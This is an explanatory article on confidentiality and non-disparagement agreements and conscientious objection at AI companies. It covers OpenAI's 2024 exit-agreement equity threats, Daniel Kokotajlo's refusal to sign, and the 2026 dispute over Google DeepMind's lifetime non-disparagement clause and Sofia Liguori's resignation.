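# Refusing to sign non-disclosure agreements, and conscientious objection inside AI companies

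## What is being refused: confidentiality, non-disparagement and the work itself

People who work at AI companies sign contracts that limit what they may tell outsiders. In recent years some of them have objected publicly, either to the contracts or to the work. A few risked large sums of money rather than promise never to criticise a former employer. Others refused to help with military projects, resigned with an open letter, or raised a safety concern with someone outside the company. Most of the known cases come from three firms. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit about eleven years ago, makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, based in London. Anthropic, about five years old, makes the Claude assistant.

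The best-known refusals in AI were not refusals of non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid a person to reveal specified confidential information, although the press tends to call the contract disputes "NDA" disputes. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he declined to sign a promise not to disparage the company. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining stayed in force. In November 2026, The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* blurred the same distinction in covering a dispute at DeepMind. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the researchers there objected to a contract term that restricts criticism for life.

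### Secrets and criticism

Engineers normally sign an NDA when they join a company. At a frontier AI company, which builds the most capable general-purpose models, the NDA covers such things as the weights (the numbers a model learns in training and uses to work), training methods, test results for unreleased models, product plans and customers' data. The duty of confidentiality usually continues after the engineer leaves. Companies insist on NDAs because American trade-secret law protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the standard measure is a signed NDA from everyone with access. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* describes the kind of dispute these agreements are meant for. In November 2026 Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, alleged in a New York court that a former senior engineer had used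 a company-paid Claude account to plan his move to a rival, and had ignored the chatbot's warnings that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information with him.

Hardly anyone in AI objects to NDAs of this sort, and an engineer who did would probably not get the job. Even visitors sign them, and one AI safety researcher has signed OpenAI's at least three times, for a month of work there, an event, and a talk at the office. But former staff who are unsure what an NDA covers may decide to say nothing about the company at all, including things they are free to discuss.

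A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids criticism of the company, even when the criticism reveals nothing confidential. A former employee bound by one could breach it by saying, "I have read the safety policy on the company's website, and I think it is too weak to prevent a disaster," even though the policy is public. If the company had not announced its next model, the same employee would breach an NDA by saying, "The next model finished training in March, and it is the best thing we have ever built," because the remark reveals confidential information, even though it praises the company.

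How far a non-disparagement clause extends depends on its wording and on how people read it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the term from OpenAI's exit agreement. It prohibited "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made in a way reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation. Defamation law already covers false and damaging claims, but "disparaging" and "derogatory", read literally, also cover true statements. One signer, who later worked at METR, an independent body that tests AI models, wrote in the comments that they had assumed the clause did not ban true or reasonable criticism because such a ban would be absurd. Legal advice they received later suggested that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

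The same former employee noticed how much non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements overlap. An NDA already forbids criticism based on what the employee saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public facts. Refusing the clause therefore preserves less freedom than the headlines suggest. A researcher who refuses it can call a published safety policy inadequate, but still may not describe the meeting that led to this opinion.

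Outsiders give weight to a former employee's judgement of a company even without the particulars, so the freedom to voice it is arguably worth something. OpenAI's agreement also required signers to keep its terms confidential "now and forever", which meant they could not safely tell anyone what it contained. People who refused to sign had made no such promise.

### The work itself

Other employees do not object to their contract but refuse a task. This is called conscientious objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* defines as a refusal to conform to some rule, mandate or legal directive out of personal opposition to it. Its examples include conscripts who will not serve and public officials who will not issue same-sex marriage licences. At a company the rule comes from the employer, so conscientious objection at work is openly refusing, on moral grounds,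 to sign or do something the employer asks for. This definition covers both a researcher who declines an exit agreement and an engineer who will not work on a weapon.

Engineers can refuse on the basis of their profession's ethics as well as their private morals. Most engineering societies have a code of ethics that puts the public's safety, health and welfare first (Scientific American, *When Engineers Become Whistleblowers*). Legal exemptions for conscience are familiar in the armed forces and in health care, where Von Bergen's *Conscience in the Workplace* (2009) describes the underlying question as whether to make people choose between leaving a job and violating their conscience. Most of the American conscience laws it discusses define conscience broadly enough to include almost any moral or ethical principle. No comparable exemption seems to have been written for AI engineers, who mostly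 depend on their employer's tolerance.

Conscientious objection is easy to confuse with other things unhappy employees do. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the person acts openly, whether they disclose inside information, and whether they want to change the company or only to avoid taking part in what they think is wrong.

| Act | Is it open? | Does it disclose inside information? | Usual aim |
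|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious objection | Yes, at least towards the employer | No | Clean hands, often change as well |
| Whistleblowing | Sometimes; the person may stay anonymous | Yes | To stop a wrong or a danger |
| Leaking | Usually not | Yes | Anything from reform to gossip |
| Striking | Yes | No | To change what the company does, or what it pays |
| Quiet resignation | The departure is visible, the reason is not | No | Clean hands |

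The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the conscientious objector, who acts openly, with the "conscientious evader", who does not. A man who opposes a war may openly refuse the draft and accept arrest, or he may slip away. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes how the research engineer Sofia Liguori moved from something close to evasion to open objection. The day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon in April 2026, she stopped working by combining sick leave with holiday, which looks like any other absence on a timesheet. In October she resigned, with an internal letter that gave her reasons and urged colleagues to "stay human".

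Disclosure sets whistleblowing apart. Cooke (2015), in *Whistle Blowing*, dates the word to the 1970s but thinks the practice is as old as human society. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* strictly defines a whistleblower as a member of an organisation who justifiably believes that serious moral or legal wrongdoing is happening there. To stop it, this person passes information about it to someone, inside or outside the organisation, whom they are not authorised to contact.

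Taken literally, this definition excludes employees who use the company's official hotline and dangers that involve no wrongdoing. A looser definition is more useful for AI companies, because much of what worries their staff is risk that no law yet forbids. Under the looser definition, an insider tells someone who can act on it about suspected wrongdoing or danger.

A leak also discloses information, but the source usually hides, and the motive may have nothing to do with conscience. Some cases can be hard to classify. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* that in autumn 2026 OpenAI parted with two safety researchers and a programme manager who had allegedly shared sensitive details with an outside group that tests AI models. Whatever their motives were, the allegation concerned confidentiality and could have arisen even if nobody had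 criticised OpenAI.

A refuser's aim is the hardest thing to judge from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of pure clean hands is Jehovah's Witnesses who will not salute the flag but do not want to abolish the salute for everyone else. Few of the AI cases look like that. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, said that he spent months urging stronger restrictions on military use before he resigned over Google's Pentagon deal (Kanchwala, 2026, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). A colleague who disliked the deal just as much but resigned without giving a reason would have kept equally clean hands, but the company would not have learned of the objection. One engineer who declines a project creates a staffing problem, but when a whole team declines, the effect is close to a protest, whatever each member intended.

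### When an employee can object

A candidate can first refuse before being hired, by asking the company to strike out a clause or by turning down the offer. The candidate has the least to lose by refusing at this stage, but also knows the least about what there might be to criticise. Overlooking the clause is no excuse. In *call for attorneys for openai employees and ex employees*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a lawyer explained that the law presumes people have read and understood what they sign, even when the document is too long for that to be realistic. At DeepMind the restriction on criticism was part of the employment contract, so the choice came at the start. Radar Digital reported that Google has since changed the contracts of new hires, while the older agreements remained in dispute.

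During employment, people more often refuse the work itself. An employee can decline an assignment, ask for a transfer, sign a petition or join a strike. They may lose their job as a result, along with any pay that depends on staying.

When an employee leaves, the company may offer a separation agreement, a contract that usually trades money or rights for promises. The NDA from the first day already protects the company's secrets, so the company typically wants something new, such as a waiver of legal claims or a promise not to disparage it. A new promise needs something in return. The two sides' promises don't have to be of equal value, the lawyer in the same forum thread noted, and a company might offer only its own promise not to disparage the employee. More commonly it offers severance pay, and then a person who refuses to sign loses only the severance. The OpenAI refusals became famous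 because the company put at risk equity that people had already earned.

Someone who has already signed can ask the company for a release, or break the term and accept the risk. It matters whether the term restricts disclosure or criticism. Christopher Wylie broke true NDAs when he revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy where he had worked, had harvested around 50 million Facebook profiles to target voters. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Berkeley law professor Katyal, describes him as one of the first and few technology whistleblowers to risk liability in this way. Liguori broke a restriction on criticism, and *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits her with helping to force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff.

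### Pay that is hard to turn into cash

Much of an AI researcher's pay comes as equity, meaning shares or similar rights in the company. Employees earn it in instalments, a process called vesting. Often nothing vests until a date known as the cliff, commonly a year after joining. Employees who leave normally lose their unvested equity, whatever they sign, but most people would assume that they keep any vested equity. One former OpenAI employee who commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* had left before the cliff, and so had no vested equity to lose.

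Shares in a private company do not trade on a stock exchange, so staff generally have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which holders can turn their equity into cash. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), citing figures from the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI held at least eight such sales in five years, worth more than $9 billion to its employees. Anthropic held its first in May 2025 and arranged another early in 2026.

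Holders may be able to do little with their equity between sales. The METR employee who had signed OpenAI's exit agreement wanted to sell sooner, to avoid a conflict of interest, but had to wait for a chance to do so. OpenAI did not allow this person to donate the equity or give it to another employee. Wilson notes that some holders at private companies also owe tax on their equity before they can sell any of it. A company can therefore make a former employee's equity effectively worthless for years by excluding them from its tender offers, without taking the equity away.

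## OpenAI's exit agreements and the employees who would not sign

OpenAI first threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested equity and later, in at least one case, with exclusion from its tender offers. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that the company's exit agreement banned former employees from criticising it for life. Five days later her second story, in Vox, reproduced the main documents from hundreds of leaked pages. By 23 May OpenAI had dropped the clause and was writing to former staff to release them from it.

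### How a release of claims became a promise of silence

OpenAI paid its staff partly in "units", its form of equity. The rules for these units were in the incorporation documents of a holding company, which few employees had any reason to study. Under those rules, former employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days. In a general release, an employee normally gives up any legal claims against the company, such as claims over unpaid wages or discrimination. A recruit who read the rules would have learned that OpenAI would ask for a release, but not that the release would ban criticism of the company.

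The same documents gave OpenAI other powers over a former employee's equity. It could reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero, and it could choose who took part in tender offers. Newsio (2024) quotes another provision that let OpenAI buy out a holder at any time for the "fair market value" of the units. A holder forced to sell at a fair price loses no money at the time of the sale but misses any later growth in the company's value.

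Departing employees received a separation letter telling anyone with vested units that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep those units. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, its vice-president of people, signed the letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release.

Besides giving up legal claims and agreeing not to disparage OpenAI, employees who signed the release promised not to compete with the company or poach from it. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Kokotajlo said that the warning about equity was at the top of the document and the promise not to criticise the company came a couple of pages later. He knew several people who had signed on their last day without reading all of it, and he thought some of them never noticed the clause.

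OpenAI offered nothing in return except the units the employee had already earned. Vox compared this to taking back salary already paid, and reported that people in the technology industry regard vested equity as close to sacred.

Signing did not end the threat either, since according to Piper, a signer who later broke the agreement could lose their equity. The agreement also made signers liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" from a breach. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* took this to mean that a critical blog post could in principle cost its writer more than they owned. The post also interpreted a separate ban on interfering with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and others as forbidding almost anything that might hurt its business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the ban only stopped people from stealing those relationships. The post's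 writers replied that they were not lawyers and could not be sure he was wrong, and a departing employee would have had no better way to tell.

Piper reported that signers could not disclose the terms or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. People who had left therefore could not warn those about to leave, who first saw the terms when the papers arrived. Outsiders could easily mistake former employees' silence for a lack of complaints.

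Kwon told employees that the equity provision dated from 2019. The promise not to disparage is older, and *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* traces it to 2017 or earlier. One commenter on the post, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was only a non-profit, had signed an exit agreement that contained no threat to equity because the commenter had none. OpenAI seems to have added the threat to an existing clause once it began paying people in equity. The post estimates that more than 500 people may have signed over the years. This rough figure comes from an incomplete list of former staff, and several people the post had singled out later reported that they had never signed.

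### Seven days to sign, and a second threat

The equity rules allowed 60 days for signing, but in two cases Vox reviewed, OpenAI sent long, complicated documents that expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks, and the company answered that not signing "could impact your equity" and that it was "just doing things by the book".

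Vox consulted four experts in employment and labour law about that last claim. One of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". The employees had little chance of hearing this from their own lawyers within a week.

One former employee took legal advice and declined to sign the first agreement he received. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units. It warned him in new papers that people who did not sign "will not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

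Threatening to block sales was probably safer for the company than threatening to cancel vested units. Cancelling vested units takes away something the employee owns, whereas the incorporation documents already let OpenAI decide who could sell. The two threats had much the same effect on the employee, but Vox pointed out that blocking sales let OpenAI say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

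Vox asked OpenAI whether it had used this tactic or planned to. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been eligible to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". But the threat concerned access to the sales, and OpenAI was already giving former employees worse access than current ones. CNBC (2024) reported in June that OpenAI had held three tender rounds, the first in mid-2021 and the latest ending in March 2024, and that former employees had typically sold months after current staff. According to Newsio, former employees could sell at most $2 million of equity in at least two of the rounds, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Under those limits, someone with $6 million of units could sell everything in one round while employed but would need three rounds after leaving. Fortune (2024) reported that earlier sales had also penalised former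 employees who joined competitors.

An employee who received the second threat had good reason to believe it, because OpenAI had already used its control over tender offers to treat former employees worse than current ones, and its documents allowed it to go further.

### What Kokotajlo stood to lose

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 after two years there. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally more capable than people. He and his wife discussed the exit agreement, consulted friends and took some legal advice.

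In a LessWrong thread started by the user simeon_c, he wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company later, but wasn't sure yet what he would say and was a bit scared of media attention. He expected keeping that ability to cost him a large sum, even though he might hardly use it.

He told Patel that he and his wife had not been certain to refuse, and that there was a very powerful argument for signing. He could sign, keep the money and criticise OpenAI anyway, because the company would hardly dare to sue a former employee over a blog post or cancel his equity. He guessed that many of his colleagues had reasoned this way. But he did not know the law and was afraid of breaking it by accident. He also thought such agreements might be standard practice. He later learned that agreements not to disparage an employer are fairly common in the technology industry, but companies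 usually offer a bonus for signing them.

Press reports put the equity at nearly $2 million, and Patel spoke of at least that much. Kokotajlo wrote in the LessWrong thread that the equity was hard to value but was probably about 85 percent of his family's net worth "at least". He confirmed to another user that the family kept $15 for every $85 he was giving up. If the equity was worth $2 million, the family had about $2.35 million before the refusal and at most about $350,000 after it, since he called 85 percent a minimum.

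These figures measure his wealth, not his standard of living. Kokotajlo told readers of the thread not to worry about his family, and said in the later interview that the money made basically no difference to their well-being because two years at OpenAI had left them with plenty. Most of what he risked was money he couldn't have spent before OpenAI's next tender offer.

Kokotajlo almost certainly kept his equity. By the time Piper's first story appeared, he had said publicly, and believed, that he had to give it up to leave without signing. But the rules gave him 60 days after leaving to sign. He had announced his departure by 18 April, so if he left that month, the deadline fell in June, several weeks after the story. OpenAI dropped the threat before then, and its notice to former employees promised not to cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed. In the interview a year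 later, Kokotajlo said the episode had worked out better than he expected. He contrasted his case with that of a colleague who, as he understood it, had lost his equity.

The equity would be worth far more now. Investors valued OpenAI at $86 billion in February 2024. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reported in August 2026 that the company had bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, at a valuation of $852 billion. A $2 million stake that grew in line with the company's valuation would now be worth almost $20 million. Its actual value would be lower because OpenAI has issued many new shares to investors, but an employee who gave up the equity in 2024 would still have lost several times the reported sum.

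### Others who refused or held out

The colleague was Leopold Aschenbrenner, another researcher, who left shortly before Kokotajlo. He had been at OpenAI for less than a year, so he had no vested equity. As Kokotajlo understood it, OpenAI offered to let some of his equity vest if he signed, and he refused. The company had no reason to reverse itself in his case because, as in an ordinary separation agreement, it had offered him something he did not already own. Refusing therefore cost him more in the end than it cost Kokotajlo, whose agreement was improper.

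Vox described other people who resisted for a time, such as the two who asked for longer deadlines and the man who sought legal advice after declining the first agreement. It is hard to say how many separate people these were, because Vox did not name them and Patel later referred to an exchange with OpenAI in Piper's reporting as Kokotajlo's. Vox found that most of the others gave in under the pressure.

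A few former employees, including Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, have said publicly that they are not bound by the agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* does not establish whether they refused to sign it or never received it. Kokotajlo is the only person the post clearly identifies as having received the agreement and refused to sign.

### How OpenAI backed down

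OpenAI did not answer Piper's questions in time for her first story on 17 May. After it appeared, a spokesperson sent a statement saying that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign a release or non-disparagement agreement. Piper's sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

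The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. He added that the company had been correcting its standard paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him to have it fixed.

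This first concession removed the penalty for refusing to sign, but hundreds of people who had already signed were still bound by their promises unless they approached the chief executive individually. A commenter in simeon_c's thread noticed that the offer did not mention people who, like Kokotajlo, had declined to sign.

In his own message to employees, which leaked to Vox, Kwon wrote that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier and that the delay was "on me".

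On 22 May, Vox published the documents. At OpenAI's weekly meeting that day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024), Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered employees' questions about the agreements. OpenAI told Vox the same day that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It said it would also release former employees from the clauses they had signed, except where the clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee.

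OpenAI sent the notices to former employees on 23 May. CNBC (2024), which saw the memo, reported that the company promised not to cancel vested units or enforce non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms.

None of this guaranteed that former employees could sell their equity. Vox had urged OpenAI to promise that it would not exclude anyone from a sale for refusing to sign or for criticising the company, and OpenAI had not yet done so. On 11 June, CNBC reported that former employees were worried about the sales. Later that month OpenAI told staff that current and former employees would take part equally in its annual tender offers, and walked back the provision on forced repurchases. In December, Fortune noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three leaders of its rival Anthropic who had once worked at OpenAI, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they still held.

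### What the executives knew

Altman wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". This is harder to accept because he had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the signature page were his. Gizmodo concluded that the leak suggested he did know. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, and Kwon apologized but did not answer the question.

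Chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers draft for them, and may not read every clause. Altman could have approved the holding company's structure without noticing what it allowed OpenAI to do to people who left. Kwon's account that he and his team discovered the provision only in spring 2024 is harder to believe, because the separation letter he signed stated plainly that people had to sign a release to keep their units.

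Even if OpenAI's leaders did not know about the threat to equity, other staff did, and were citing it in emails to departing colleagues that same spring.

OpenAI's claim that it never took back anyone's vested equity may well be true. No known case contradicts it. Aschenbrenner had no vested units to lose, and OpenAI dropped the threat, probably before Kokotajlo's 60 days ran out. But the claim, even if true, is weak evidence about how serious the threat was, because nearly everyone signed. Only an employee who refused to sign and then missed the deadline would have tested the threat, and no such person from the years before 2024 has come forward.

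### Who was released

OpenAI told Vox that it was contacting former employees who had signed the standard agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of them. The exception for mutual clauses explains at least part of why it wasn't releasing everyone. The people with mutual clauses are probably mainly senior people who had the bargaining power to negotiate their own exits, and they may well know more about the company than most.

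Commenters on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* compared their notices, which did not all have the same effect. In one version, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which covers every term but is only a statement of intent. Another version released the person only from the promises not to disparage or solicit, so, read literally, it left the duty to keep the agreement secret in place.

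One former employee said OpenAI had released them from their promise not to disparage the company, but they could not say so publicly without revealing that the promise had existed. They wrote to the human resources department for permission and spoke publicly only after receiving it, but others may have been less willing to ask.

The former employee at METR mentioned earlier had a different doubt. The original agreement stated that the parties could change it only in writing signed by both of them, but OpenAI had sent an informal email. A court might well hold the company to that email anyway. But this person also wanted a reputation for keeping agreements, so that AI companies would trust them with confidential information. Someone with that motive would still have reason to keep a promise that the company had merely decided not to enforce.

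When the post appeared, only five people had publicly reported being released, out of possibly more than 500 signers. The post said it was likely that OpenAI had not written to everyone. The low number is weak evidence for this, because people who believed the secrecy clause still bound them would also have kept quiet about their release. Ars Technica's *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees* (2024) reported that Andrew Carr, a former employee, posted the full memo on X. This made OpenAI's promise public but did not show who had received the memo.

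### What caused the reversal

Kokotajlo's refusal was not enough to change the policy. OpenAI knew in April that he had not signed. It says it began correcting its paperwork around then, and his departure may have been the reason. But it did not tell the hundreds of people who had already signed, and its first public concession still required them to come forward. If nobody had gone to the press, OpenAI could have quietly made an exception for him alone.

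The timing suggests that OpenAI made its concessions mainly because of publicity, since each one covered roughly what had just become public. OpenAI promised not to cancel equity within a day of the first story, which revealed the threat to do so. It offered a general release from the non-disparagement clause only when Vox was publishing the documents. In June, it granted equal access to tender offers after CNBC reported on how it treated former employees in those sales.

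Kokotajlo's refusal to sign made the publicity possible. For the first story, Piper needed a named source to confirm that leaving without signing meant giving up a fortune, and Kokotajlo, unlike most of the people who knew this, had not promised to keep it secret. OpenAI could answer the accusation with a careful denial until documents emerged with its executives' signatures on them.

Pressure from current employees probably mattered as much as the press coverage. Vox's sources described a firestorm inside OpenAI after the first story, and Bloomberg reported that employees had been raising concerns. They had a stake in the matter because they would face the same agreement when they left. They also had leverage, since six months earlier the board had dismissed Altman and then backed down after he arranged to take most of the staff with him to Microsoft. Kokotajlo said he had expected a small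 news story and some sympathy from people in AI safety, but not that the company's own employees would come out in support and force a change. He described seeing it as "kind of like a spiritual experience".

The agreement's legal weakness is a less convincing explanation for OpenAI's retreat. It helps explain why OpenAI switched from one threat to another when an employee took legal advice, and it made retreat easier, because OpenAI might have lost the clause in court anyway. But the agreement had been just as weak since 2019. OpenAI also gave up its power to exclude former employees from tender offers, which had a firmer basis in its documents than cancelling vested units did.

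The story also came out during a bad week for OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team on the long-term risks of AI, had just resigned, and people were already asking why those who left said so little. The actress Scarlett Johansson was also accusing the company of imitating her voice. At another time, the story might have drawn less attention and fewer concessions from OpenAI.

Patel suggested in the interview that the threat had always been an obvious bluff that would fail as soon as someone told a journalist. It did fail within a week, but it had worked for about five years, mainly because people who signed could not discuss the agreements with each other. Kokotajlo could not have known in April 2024 how the public or his former colleagues would react. In June he and other current and former employees of AI companies published the Right to Warn letter, which asked the whole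 industry to give up such agreements, and in July whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator about OpenAI's contracts.

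## Non-disparagement clauses at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Some British employees of Google DeepMind agreed to a non-disparagement clause in their employment contracts before their first day of work, whereas OpenAI's employees usually first saw theirs when they left. The DeepMind clause banned those employees from criticising Google publicly for the rest of their lives. It became a public issue in October 2026, when the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned and broke it.

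### A promise made before the first day

Many DeepMind staff signed a non-disparagement clause as a condition of employment, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). A job candidate cannot weigh such a clause separately, because it comes in one package with the salary, the shares and the work. Departing employees, by contrast, can calculate what they would lose by refusing a separation agreement. This is ordinarily severance pay, but at OpenAI it was vested equity.

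In theory, a sought-after researcher could insist on better terms, but many people at DeepMind have evidently signed noncompetes, which stop them from joining a rival for a set period after they leave. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who went on to lead AI work at Microsoft, said that a DeepMind employee wrote to him every week asking how to escape a contract they had already signed. "Don't sign these contracts," he urged, as quoted in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. Google responded that its contracts were in line with the market. Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing* agreed with de Freitas, arguing that companies compete hard enough for experienced AI staff that people should be able to avoid such terms.

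A non-disparagement clause is probably harder to negotiate away than a noncompete. Engineers can foresee wanting another job, but few expect to criticize a company they are eager to join. A candidate who asks to remove the clause also risks looking like someone who plans to criticize the company.

Liguori is an example of how little a new recruit knows. She told Breese (2026), in *‘Nice face of the devil’*, that she knew "nothing" about Project Nimbus when she joined DeepMind in May 2023. Nimbus is a cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021. Google's published AI principles still ruled out weapons and surveillance when she joined. The company removed that pledge in February 2025 and announced its classified agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026. Liguori's promise not to criticise the company stayed in force even though Google was free to change its policy.

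A clause signed at hiring also avoids one of the legal weaknesses of OpenAI's agreement. A commenter in *call for attorneys for openai employees and ex employees*, relying on press reports, thought OpenAI's agreement completely unenforceable because it surprised people with a ban on criticism when they left and gave them nothing new in return. A DeepMind employee would struggle to use either argument, because the ban was in the contract from the start and Google gave them a job in return. They would have to rely on other rules, such as British whistleblowing law.

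On the other hand, Google has less control over a former employee's money than OpenAI had. Its parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so people who leave can sell their vested shares without waiting for a tender offer. Google would have to go to court to punish a former employee for criticism, whereas OpenAI could have excluded a critic from its next tender offer, and the critic would have had to sue.

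Once a DeepMind employee has signed, there is no later agreement to refuse, and the only refusal left is to break the promise.

### Liguori breaks the clause

Liguori, an Italian who lives in London, worked on routing electricity through the grid more efficiently to reduce carbon emissions, a problem with no obvious military use. Her project belonged to a team called the Impact Accelerator, which looked for beneficial uses of AI. She told Biddle that DeepMind had been "a dream company".

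She changed her mind during her maternity leave, when she followed the war in Gaza and learned more about Nimbus. Breese reports that the $1.2 billion contract bars Google and Amazon from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Google has said that its work for Israel is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads", but this did not reassure Liguori. Soon after returning to work in August 2025, she sent her immediate colleagues a letter urging them to act. She came to see her own project as "the nice face of the devil", because it made the company look good while other teams served armies.

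Over the next year she joined staff campaigns and tried to persuade executives, without success. She also criticised the company publicly while she still worked there. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* repeats a comment she made to Bloomberg under her own name. She said that Google had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust the leadership, "but it's all left very broad". The comment was mild, though a strict reading of a ban on criticism might cover it. Google did not dismiss her, and she resigned in October.

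She told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". Google's parent company, Alphabet, was worth around $3.5 trillion.

In her resignation letter she wrote that she no longer expected DeepMind's technology to have "a net positive impact on society". She then gave interviews to several news organisations. According to Radar Digital, she told the BBC that in principle she could never criticise Google, but that she had decided to disregard the restriction. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she said that speaking was worth the legal risk because "even just a single person" who breaks the rules from the inside makes a difference. She recorded this interview days before anyone knew that Google would not enforce the clause.

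Her criticism drew largely on public facts. She told Ette Media that people inside Google and an outside consultancy had warned the company that Nimbus could facilitate human rights violations, and that Google had been advised not to supply AI tools. Journalists had already reported those warnings by 2025, so she probably revealed no secret by repeating them. She complained more broadly that Google was giving armed forces its technology without restrictions and giving up any power to monitor its use. An ordinary NDA would hardly have restricted such statements, but the non-disparagement clause covered them.

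### Who is bound

After Liguori spoke, colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) attributes the checks to two resignations that October, both over military work. Employees organised an internal discussion of the clause, and dozens took part. Some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November.

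Accounts differ on which staff the clause covers. The A.V. Club wrote as though it applied to DeepMind's staff in general, and Breese described it as an agreement "signed by Google employees". International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) more cautiously said that "some London-based employees" had such contracts, and that the Post had based its report on one contract and interviews with two current workers.

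The clause seems to bind some, and perhaps most, of the British staff whom DeepMind hired before Google recently changed its contracts. Liguori worked in London, the colleagues who found similar clauses were in Britain, and Google later addressed its reassurance to its British staff. No comparable contract from DeepMind's American offices has become public.

Nobody has published how many people the clause binds. For scale, Fortune (2026) reported in May that a union would represent around 1,000 staff tied to DeepMind's London office if Google recognised it. Some of them may have contracts without the clause, but a lifetime ban also binds people who have left, and that group grows every year.

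### What Google conceded

A Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently changed its contracts for new hires, removing the section that extended the ban beyond employment. Google left existing contracts unchanged, and no report since early November suggests that it has amended them.

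New hires will be free to criticise Google after they leave, but apparently not while they work there, because Google removed only the part of the ban that applied after employment. People who left under an old contract are still formally bound by the ban, but Google has promised not to enforce it. Current employees with old contracts, who have been asking for a change, gain nothing from these concessions until they resign.

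Liguori's resignation very likely prompted the promise, about two weeks later, not to enforce the clause. It is less clear whether her resignation also led to the change in contracts for new hires, because Google described that change only as recent and may have made it before she left.

"We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility," the Google spokesperson said, and the company pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns. Such channels can work well when an engineer finds a fault that managers would want to fix. But Liguori objected to contracts that executives had signed deliberately, and she had already tried talking to them. Internal channels also don't inform the public. One employee told the Post that the public "deserves to know" about harms from AI, and that people often learn of them only when insiders speak out.

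### Why an unenforced clause still deters people

An employee also told the Post that if the clause is not enforceable, "then the reason is to basically intimidate people". Google may instead have kept the clause by default, since lawyers often reuse old contracts and a clause can survive for years because nobody thinks about it. The clause can still keep people quiet, whatever the company's motive was.

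A former employee gains little personally from criticising Google and could lose a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that Google would sue over a critical article, and that defending the case would cost £200,000. The expected cost of publishing is then £2,000. Many people would not pay that much to publish an article, so they would drop it even though they were 99 percent sure that Google would not sue. Google would never have to threaten them, and nobody else would know about the article.

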